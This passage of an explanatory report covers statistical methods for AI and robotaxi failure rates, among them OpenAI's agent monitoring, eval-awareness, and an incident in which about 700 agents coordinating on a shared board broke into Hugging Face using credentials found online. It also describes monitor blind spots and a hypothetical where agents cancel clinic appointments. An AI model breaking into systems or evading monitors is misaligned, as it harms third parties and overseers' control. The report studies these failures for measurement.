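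The way testers choose hard cases could produce a gap like this. Suppose an old and a new model each give a bad answer in 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations, and 500 of these conversations are the same for both. On a test built from the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model would fail every case and the new one would fail half. The new model would seem twice as good, although people using it would get just as many bad answers. OpenAI did not say which model's failures, if any, guided its selection. Or the company may have trained the new model to follow the same written guides that it used for scoring, and the training may have worked better on test-like conversations than on real ones.

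A low failure rate on a hard test doesn't guarantee an even lower rate in use, because testers can include only the problems they have thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. Models may also behave differently if they can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" and the broader question of whether test results carry over to real use.

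Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes one way to look for unexpected failures. A reasoning model reads real conversations and uses people's reactions to identify when the chatbot did something wrong. This should work well when a user complains about a deleted file. It is less likely to catch flattery or cases where the user was glad to have a false belief confirmed.

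### No serious events in tens of millions of sessions

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The system looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company intended. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI designed for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many because employees were deliberately testing the system.

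The rate of moderate alerts is uncertain because "tens of millions" of sessions covers a wide range. The rate would be 1 in 20,000 with 20 million sessions and 1 in 90,000 with 90 million. Excluding the deliberate tests would lower it, but "many" is too vague to show by how much. Some of the remaining alerts may also be false alarms.

Finding no events at the highest level is good news, but it does not show that the rate is zero. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, the **rule of three**. If each session has a probability p of containing a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

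**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 10 million sessions pass without a serious event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 3 in 10 million, or about one per 3.3 million sessions.

This assumes that the monitor would have caught any event that occurred. If it catches only some of them, the bound is higher:

**upper bound = 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity)**

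| Share of serious events the monitor catches | Upper bound on the rate | Expected events in 10 million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| Half | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| A tenth | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| None | No bound | Unknown |

A monitor that catches a tenth of serious events could record none even if about 30 had happened. The monitor's sensitivity matters at least as much as the number of sessions, but it is much harder to measure.

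Sessions that nobody monitors don't belong in n. Later in 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI offered some evidence of its monitor's sensitivity in March. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. By the rule of three, if employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had caught them all, it could still be missing up to about 10% of incidents of that kind. Employees are also much more likely to notice an agent that ignores an instruction than one that conceals its aims, which is the behavior the highest severity level covers. The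 monitor might therefore catch everything employees report but very few cases of concealment.

The deliberate tests don't belong in a rate of real misbehaviour, but they could provide better evidence about the monitor. If OpenAI published how many simulated cases its staff had planted, the share flagged would be a direct estimate of the monitor's sensitivity to such cases.

By October 2026 OpenAI was running a monitoring system with four automated layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways of evaluating and improving the system, including tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the monitor). Like employee reports, recorded incidents include only what somebody noticed. Simulated attacks are informative only if real misbehaviour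 would look similar.

An audit of a random sample of ordinary sessions avoids both problems, but serious events are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one serious event per million sessions, reviewers would have to reread 3 million sessions and find no missed events.

### One break-in or 700

The rule of three also requires the sessions to be independent, and sessions that run the same model on similar tasks often aren't. Suppose the 10 million sessions came from 50,000 software projects, and all the sessions within a project go wrong together or not at all. OpenAI would then have observed 50,000 independent cases, and the upper bound would be 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000, instead of 1 in 3.3 million. Real sessions fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

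Agents can strongly influence one another, as an attack in July 2026 showed. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack.

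Before the investigation, people believed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's report did not give a number, but the company confirmed the figure of 700.

Hundreds of these 700 agents followed other agents to a target rather than each deciding to look for one. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. After another agent repeated the trick and posted it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Many also shared a motive, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

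The number of events therefore depends on the unit. Wijk and colleagues don't give an exact number of agents launched, so the table assumes 30,000. It also assumes that OpenAI ran 200 comparable experiments in the same year without another break-in. The intervals treat the units in each row as independent.

| Event | Count | Exposure | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in | 1 | 200 experiments | 0.5% | 0.01%–2.8% |
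| An agent joining a break-in | 700 | 30,000 agents launched | 2.3% | 2.2%–2.5% |
| An agent joining a break-in | 700 | 1,200 agents on the board | 58% | 56%–61% |

The interval for the single break-in is very wide, with an upper end more than 200 times its lower end. The other two are much too narrow because they were calculated as if each agent were independent evidence. The count might have been zero if that one agent had never found the credentials, or 3,000 if the board had attracted agents faster.

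Statisticians allow for clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

**effective number = number of agents ÷ (1 + (agents per group − 1) × correlation)**

The correlation is 0 if agents in the same group behave independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. Suppose 30,000 agents worked in 20 experiments of 1,500 each, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 1,499 × 0.5, or about 750, so the 30,000 agents provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. With only one experiment, nobody can estimate how much the rate would vary between experiments.

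An estimate of how often to expect a break-in should count the attack as one break-in and accept the wide interval. Estimating how readily these agents join an attack already in progress requires a different denominator. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly joined it. This is strong evidence about what these models did in that situation, but it covers only one situation, in which every newcomer could see that others had already joined.

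The number of agents also affects the damage, since 700 can try more lines of attack than one. "One break-in, involving about 700 agents out of tens of thousands" is a better description than a company's "one incident", which hides the scale, or a critic's "700 incidents", which implies that agents went wrong independently 700 times.

### The case for publishing imperfect figures

OpenAI acknowledges that its later measurements of sensitive conversations may not be comparable with its earlier ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. It argues that the measurements are still an important way to track its direction and progress. Anthropic points out that even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people when so many use AI. A company that waited for a perfect detector before publishing figures would report nothing about these people in the meantime.

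Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Without the 0.15% figure, there would be no independent estimate of the self-harm trend to criticise. But a company that publishes a rate risks headlines about a million suicidal users, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. If readers treat every published figure as an admission of guilt, they give companies a good reason to withhold figures.

Reports of individual cases can be useful even when they don't show how often a behaviour occurs. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Other developers can check whether their own models do the same things. But six reports in six months doesn't mean one failure a month, because OpenAI decides which cases to write up.

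The main weakness of all these voluntary figures is that companies choose which ones to publish. In October 2025 OpenAI published how many users showed signs of suicidal intent and the percentage by which its answers had improved, but not what share of real answers had been bad. It must have estimated that share before and after the update to calculate a 65% reduction, so it could have published both estimates, with the same warnings about uncertainty that it gave for its other figures.

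## Which comparisons between deployments are valid

People usually want a failure rate so they can compare it with another, such as last year's, a competitor's or that of the people who did the job before. Researchers have developed these comparisons furthest for driverless cars and human drivers, because Waymo publishes its mileage and the police have long recorded human drivers' crashes.

### Matching driverless cars with human drivers

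Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. They kept only crashes that a person would have reported to the police, so that the events were similar. They also matched the driving conditions by taking human crashes and mileage from the built-up areas around those cities, and only for the years in which Waymo ran driverless cars there. They left out interstates and freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' crashes happened, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use those roads at the time.

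Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The intervals for single cities below are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact.

| | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
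|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer (66% to 84% fewer) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer (37% to 89% fewer) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer (4% to 58% fewer) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more (87% fewer to 274% more) |

The IIHS summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), notes that the Austin sample was small. With one crash instead of two, Waymo would have had 48% fewer crashes there than human drivers. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures showed 84% fewer injury crashes.

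The mix of cities hardly affects the overall figure of 68%, although human drivers and Waymo divided their miles differently. Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. If human drivers had split their miles between the cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84 instead of 4.06, and Waymo would have had 67% fewer crashes instead of 68%.

The match is looser in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city but the built-up area in the human data includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Official human mileage there also rose 29% between 2023 and 2024, possibly because of a data error or a change in reporting. If human mileage in 2024 had been the same as in 2023, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would have been 41% instead of 35%.

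Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by time of day or speed limit, so they could not match Waymo's driving to human driving on either one. Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers'. Waymo may simply drive more at night, when crash rates tend to be higher, and more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder.

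### What each outcome can show

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a speeding driver who runs into a stationary Waymo adds to Waymo's total. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 183 instead of 1,024.

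Waymo matches location more closely than IIHS did. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. Its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from using busy city streets instead of the whole built-up area.

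Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than IIHS's benchmark and 90% fewer than Waymo's own, although the two studies cover different years. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for cars that operate within the city. Waymo had an interest in which benchmark it chose, but it publishes its crash list and its mileage by location, so outsiders can test other benchmarks. For example, removing the allowance for unreported injuries lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 74%.

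The average also combines very different results for different types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the latest data the reduction at intersections is still 96%, but for rear-end crashes it is 48%.

Third-party liability claims, in which somebody seeks payment from the insured party for damage or injury, come closer than crash counts to measuring harm for which the car was responsible. A driver who hits a stationary Waymo, for example, normally has no such claim against it. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared these claims for Waymo and human-driven cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of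 Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better safety equipment explains little of the difference.

An earlier round of the claims study found 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that Swiss Re only estimated how far its customers drove. The objection is fair for the exact figures, but the customers would have to have driven about eight times as far as estimated to erase an 88% reduction.

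| Outcome | Waymo compared with human drivers | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash that a person would report | 68% fewer | Involvement in crashes of some consequence | Researchers must judge what people would report |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | Crashes that hurt people | Many Waymos are empty, and people leave some injuries unreported |
| Air bag opens in any vehicle | 82% fewer | Hard impacts | Misses many injuries to pedestrians and cyclists |
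| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | The worst harm | Waymo has had only about three such crashes |
| Liability claim for property damage | 88% fewer | Damage for which the operator may owe money | Depends on people's willingness to claim |
| Liability claim for injury | 92% fewer | Injuries for which the operator may owe money | Depends on people's willingness to claim |

Waymo does much better on all six outcomes. The larger reductions in claims also fit the finding that other drivers cause most of its crashes.

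These comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary driving. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate the same way.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has somebody in it, but a robotaxi can be empty on its way to a passenger. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. The same crash can therefore injure fewer people with a robotaxi than with a human-driven car, just because fewer people are there.

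Jang estimated how much this affects comparisons of severity. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference. Jang warns that cars with passengers may also differ from cars on their way to a pickup in their routes, times and speeds.

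The 42% measures how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. The IIHS counts allow a rough adjustment to the injury rate. If crashes of unknown severity count as injury crashes, Waymo had 21, or 75% fewer per mile than human drivers. These included 15 of its 33 crashes with people on board, but only 6 of its 31 with an empty car. If the same share of empty-car crashes had been injury crashes as of occupied-car crashes, Waymo would have had about 29, or 66% fewer per mile than human drivers.

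The 75% is still the right figure for a city's health department, because having fewer people in the car does prevent injuries. Someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo should prefer the 66%, though even that figure includes injuries to people outside the car.

Empty miles also complicate the choice of denominator. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, its 1.28 crashes per million miles become 2.56 per million miles with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. Teoh and colleagues also note that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public if they add enough traffic.

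### Tesla's comparison

Tesla publishes crash rates for its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The driver must watch the road while using either, so these rates describe a person and a system driving together.

*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) examines the effect of a change in Tesla's comparison group for Autopilot. Tesla used to split driving without Autopilot into two groups, with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In January 2023 it merged them and revised its past reports. For the first quarter of 2020, the number of crashes per 100 million miles was 44.1 with active safety features, 64.1 without them, and 61.3 for the merged group. If nothing else had changed, a merged rate that close to the higher one would mean that Teslas drove 6.3 times as far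 without active safety features as with them.

Goodall considers this highly unlikely, because emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. In 8 of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced, which is impossible for an average. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and other errors, which may explain part of the change. Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had also classified crashes differently or left some out.

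The revision made Autopilot look better. Before it, Teslas driven with active safety features but without Autopilot had 2.1 times as many crashes per mile in that quarter as Teslas on Autopilot. After it, all Teslas driven without Autopilot were counted together, and they had 3.0 times as many. Drivers at the time also used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways, where crashes are rarer.

In 2025 Tesla's executives began saying that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had compared its air-bag crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a category that includes many milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using air-bag crashes for both FSD and human drivers, and the factor of ten fell to about three.

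Even the factor of three doesn't isolate the effect of the software. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, whereas the federal rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla's automated count may also miss crashes that destroy a car's communications, according to a letter to NHTSA from two senators (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

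Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions, but it has published a defence of its method. It argues that the federal towing data are the closest match to its own major collisions, and that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is more valid anyway. The first argument is weak, because the towing data also record whether air bags opened. The second is better, because cars in the same fleet have similar equipment and report crashes in the same way.

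The same document says Tesla had no suitable national figure for the American crash rate away from highways, so it divided up the overall rate using the pattern in its own manually driven cars. It estimated minor collisions in a similar way. Its claims about these two categories therefore provide no independent evidence of how often other Americans have such crashes.

Favorable and unfavorable claims about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis have been equally shaky. In July 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). If a "notable" incident is a crash that a person would report, average human drivers in the IIHS study would have had about 1.5 over that distance, and none about one time in five. Earlier that year, Fortune (2026) reported that humans were four times safer than Tesla's robotaxis by Tesla's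 own metrics. That comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because the robotaxi crashes came from federal filings, which can include bumps that human drivers never report.

### Case mix

Drivers choose where to use FSD, and companies choose which jobs to give an AI agent. These choices determine the case mix, which is the blend of easy and hard situations a system faces, and the case mix can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, system B is better than system A at both easy and hard tasks.

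| Failures per 10,000 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Hard tasks | 20 | 15 |
| All tasks, when a tenth of A's and half of B's are hard | 3.8 | 8 |
| All tasks, if a tenth were hard for both | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| All tasks, if half were hard for both | 11 | 8 |

B's overall failure rate is more than twice A's because people give it harder work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to calculate each system's rate for the same mix of tasks, as in the last two rows. B has 37% fewer failures than A if a tenth of the tasks are hard and 27% fewer if half are, so a buyer should use the mix of work in their own business.

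Someone has to decide which tasks are hard, preferably before anyone knows whether the agent succeeded at them. If reviewers tend to call a task hard because the agent failed at it, they will move failures out of the easy group and make the agent look better at easy tasks than it is.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application to sell FSD in Europe, is a real example. It breaks down major collisions in North America in 2025 by type of road and compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

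| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, collisions per million miles | Manual, collisions per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector (busy local roads) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% fewer |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% fewer |
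| All roads | | | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% fewer |
| All roads, with FSD's mix for both | | | 0.20 | 0.39 | 49% fewer |

The last row is calculated from Tesla's counts. Matching the type of road reduces FSD's advantage from 61% to 49%, and the true effect may be even smaller. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may influence when drivers switch FSD on. Drivers would have to use FSD on stretches about half as dangerous as the average for the same type of road to explain the whole 49%.

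Nobody outside Tesla can check whether drivers are that selective. The road-by-road figures are still reasonable evidence that supervised FSD, in the conditions where people choose to use it, is associated with fewer major collisions. They do not show how the software would drive without a person ready to take over. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, is more skeptical. He wrote of the company's November 2025 report that "we can conclude nothing useful" from its marketing claims (Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*).

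### Conditions for a fair comparison

These cases suggest five conditions:

- Both sides count the same kind of event.
- Both sides detect about the same share of those events, or the analyst corrects for the difference.
- Both sides use the same unit of exposure.
- Both sides have a similar case mix, or the analyst compares like with like.
- Both sides cover the same period, or nothing else that matters changed between the periods.

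Small differences in what counts as one event can distort a comparison. Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. According to Waymo, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the fair benchmark is 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would seem to crash almost twice as often.

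Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations turned such lessons into the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, published in 2025. It recommends aligning crash outcomes with exposure and accounting for geography, road type and the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. If one system averages 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000, both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles. But the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, while the second has 50% fewer.

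Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, extend the idea to other AI systems. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to be true for a set of data to support a particular claim. The analyst begins with the claim and then covers five points:

- what ability the claim is about, and why the measured event reflects it
- what opportunity for failure the denominator measures
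- which users, places and conditions the claim covers
- how events are noticed, classified and released
- who controls the data, who chose the comparison group and who can check the result

For a coding agent, the claim might be that, among business customers in June, the new version mistakenly deleted fewer files per maintenance task than the old one. The contract would then state how the company finds mistaken deletions, whether customers chose their version, and whether an outsider may inspect the logs. A claim that the new version is "safer" would also need evidence about other kinds of harm.

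Two of these points go beyond the five conditions. A fair comparison can still measure the wrong thing, and a company that holds all the data can make choices that nobody else sees. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude companies from evaluation, because they often have the only usable exposure data. IIHS, for example, did its own analysis of Waymo's crashes but had to rely on Waymo's mileage data. Nobody has yet tested the proposed contract, and it doesn't specify how close a match has to be.

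### Five common comparisons

Here is how the five conditions apply to comparisons that people often make with AI systems.

| Comparison | Event definition | Detection | Exposure unit | Case mix | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system over time | Same, unless the rules change | Often improves | Usually the same | Drifts as people's use changes | Different |
| Two versions, assigned at random | Same | Same, if one monitor watches both | Same | Same on average | Same |
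| Two companies | Often different | Usually different | Often different | Different and mostly unknown | Easy to match |
| AI and unaided people | Needs careful matching | People's mistakes often go unrecorded | Possible to match | People may get the harder cases | Easy to match |
| Mix of incidents, without rates | Must be the same | Must miss each type equally | Not needed, but no rates either | Affects the mix | Easy to match |

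Comparing one system over time is the easiest comparison to make, but also the easiest to misread, because people give a system different work as they come to trust it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles within a year. At the collision rates on Tesla's dashboard, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% even if the software drove exactly as before on every road.

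**Randomly assigning tasks to two versions** satisfies all five conditions with the least guesswork, but detecting a difference in rare failures requires a lot of data. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate from 4 to 2 per 10,000 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a company would need about 118,000 tasks for each version. If agents can influence one another, the company should assign whole teams or customers to a version instead of single tasks, which raises the number of tasks needed.

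Published rates from two AI companies rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison, since each company writes its own definitions and runs its own detector. An outsider can make a better comparison by giving both systems the same tasks and grading the results the same way. This shows how the systems handle those tasks, but it doesn't measure how often they fail their actual users.

If a customer-service chatbot passes difficult cases to human staff, the staff can have more failures than the chatbot even if they are better at every kind of case. A fair comparison between an AI and unaided people should therefore include all cases as they arrive, before any are passed on, and preferably assign them at random. It should also make clear whether the AI works alone or with a person, which Tesla's comparison with "human drivers" does not.

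**Mix of incidents, without rates.** An analyst who has only incident records can compare the share of incidents that each type makes up. Jang found that crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. Such findings can guide engineers, but a type of crash can make up a larger share of one group's crashes even if that group has fewer of them per mile. In the IIHS data, side-on and angled crashes make up 36% of Waymo's crashes and 29% of human drivers', yet Waymo has 61% fewer of them per mile.

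### Improvement after a bad spell

A comparison over time is especially unreliable when it starts with an unusually bad period. Companies tend to add a safeguard after their worst month, and the next month is usually better whether or not the safeguard works. This is called *regression to the mean*, and it happens because an extreme result is partly due to bad luck that probably won't repeat.

Suppose a company has 200 customers who each average four incidents a quarter, with only chance variation from quarter to quarter. In any given quarter, about ten of them will have eight or more incidents, with an average of 8.7. If the company sends those ten a new safety guide and nobody reads it, their average will still fall to about four in the next quarter, and the guide will seem to have prevented more than half of their incidents.

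The figures for older Teslas without active safety features show a similar pattern. On arterial roads, Tesla recorded 20 major collisions in the first quarter of 2024 and 5 in the second, over about the same mileage. The rate fell by 77% and stayed well below its earlier level for the next six quarters. Winter weather may explain part of the high first-quarter rate. If a driver-safety campaign had started that April, it would have looked very successful even if it had no effect.

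Waymo's early years in Phoenix show how unstable crash rates can be when they are based on few crashes. Its driverless cars there had 3.05 reportable crashes per million miles in 2021, none in 2022 and 1.53 in 2023. The 2021 rate came from a single crash in 328,000 miles. Year-to-year comparisons would have shown a 100% improvement in 2022 and a sharp worsening in 2023.

The best protection is a comparison group with an equally bad record that did not get the safeguard. If the company sends its guide to five of the ten customers, chosen at random, both groups' records will improve as their luck returns to normal, and any difference between the groups may be due to the guide. With only five customers in each group, the difference would have to be large to stand out from chance.

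Without a comparison group, an analyst can estimate how much of a bad result was luck. Road engineers use the *empirical Bayes* method, which combines a site's own record with the average for similar sites:

**expected count = weight × own count + (1 − weight) × average for similar deployments**

The weight on a deployment's own count is larger when deployments really differ and smaller when most of the variation is chance. Suppose similar deployments average four incidents a quarter, and half of the variation between them is real. The expected count next quarter for a deployment with ten incidents is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A fall from ten to seven is therefore no evidence that a new safeguard worked. A fall to three would be only moderately good evidence, because chance alone can produce a count that far below seven.

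### Seven chatbots on voting

In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting in the US midterm elections. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Overall, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

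This test does well on several conditions for a fair comparison between companies. One organisation decided what counted as a wrong answer, so the result doesn't depend on each company's own monitor. Every chatbot was measured by the same unit, a single answer, and all the answers came from the same month. If the chatbots received the same questions, the case mix was equal too.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Software companies use this interface to build products, while voters mostly use the website or app. If the safeguards direct people to official election information, a test without them would measure a different deployment from the one voters use. The objection is serious in principle, because a model and a consumer product built on it can have different failure rates.

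The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards don't explain Claude's high error rate. The strength of that reply depends on how many questions the testers repeated on the web, and whether they chose them without regard to the earlier answers. The best check would be to put every question to both versions of Claude on the same day and have graders mark the answers without knowing which version gave them.

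The ranking is also reliable only if testers collect enough answers. They need about 460 answers from each chatbot to reliably distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in four, but only about 60 to distinguish one in three from one in ten. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT is therefore much easier to establish than the gap between Claude and Copilot.

An error rate per answer doesn't show which chatbot misled the most voters. If ChatGPT received ten times as many voting questions as Claude, it would have given three times as many wrong answers despite its lower error rate. Real voters may also ask easier or harder questions than the testers did, and some will check the answer before they act on it.

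Chatbots can also change during a study. *AI and Elections*, a study of answers to voters' questions by the elections nonprofit States United, reports that Google's AI switched from written summaries to lists of links partway through, in about February 2026. An average over the whole study would mix two products. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers after the October test, so that result may also be out of date.

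The 14% is not comparable with the result of an earlier test by Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that result in May. Forum AI tested fewer chatbots as part of a study of news and politics, while the October test asked about the practicalities of voting. A long answer about a candidate's record has many more places for an error than an answer giving the date of a registration deadline. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that chatbots more than halved their errors in five months.

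## What an incident database should record

Comparisons between deployments often fail because nobody recorded facts that were easy to find when the incident happened. The operator of a coding agent knows which version was running and whether a person had to approve its actions, but a researcher with only a news article two years later usually can't recover either fact.

No public database collects all the fields in the design below, which is a proposal.

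| Field | What to enter | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | One number shared by every report of the event, and a mark on the fullest report | Stops one event from counting several times |
| Dates | When the event began and ended, when someone noticed it and when someone reported it | Separates a rise in harm from a batch of late reports |
| Observed facts | What the system did, what happened next and how anyone knows | Lets a later reader apply a different definition |
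| Judgments | Who judged the cause, by what standard, and what they knew about the system | Makes it possible to test the fault labels |
| System | Version, tools it could use and safeguards switched on | Allows comparisons between versions |
| Autonomy | What the system could do without approval at the moment of the harmful action | Allows comparisons between supervised and unsupervised use |
| Task | Type and difficulty, rated without knowledge of the outcome | Allows like-for-like comparison |
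| People and agents | How many people came to harm, how many agents took part and whether they influenced one another | Distinguishes one failure with many victims from many failures |
| Discovery | Monitor, complaint, audit or news story | Shows when better detection explains a rise |

Incident records contain both facts that a log can confirm, such as "The agent deleted 400 files at 14:05", and judgments, such as "The user gave unclear instructions". People who assign fault often have a stake in the answer; for example, they may work for a company that expects a lawsuit. Editors should therefore store each judgment with its author's name and keep the earlier judgment when somebody revises it. They should also note whether the reviewer knew which company or version was involved.

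### One incident, recorded twice

Suppose a chain of clinics uses AI agents to tidy its appointment book. On 3 March one agent wrongly decides that any patient with two bookings in a month has a duplicate. It writes this rule in a shared file, two other agents follow it, and together they cancel 412 appointments. A careless editor might enter the event like this:

*20 April. Rogue AI agent deletes hundreds of patients' appointments. Severity: high. Cause: user error.*

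The entry uses the date of a newspaper article published seven weeks after the event. It lists one agent instead of three and omits who attributed the event to user error. Here is a better entry for the same event.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | C-0187, also used for the clinics' report, the developer's report and the newspaper article |
| Dates | Began and ended 3 March; noticed 5 March; reported to the developer 2 April; in the press 20 April |
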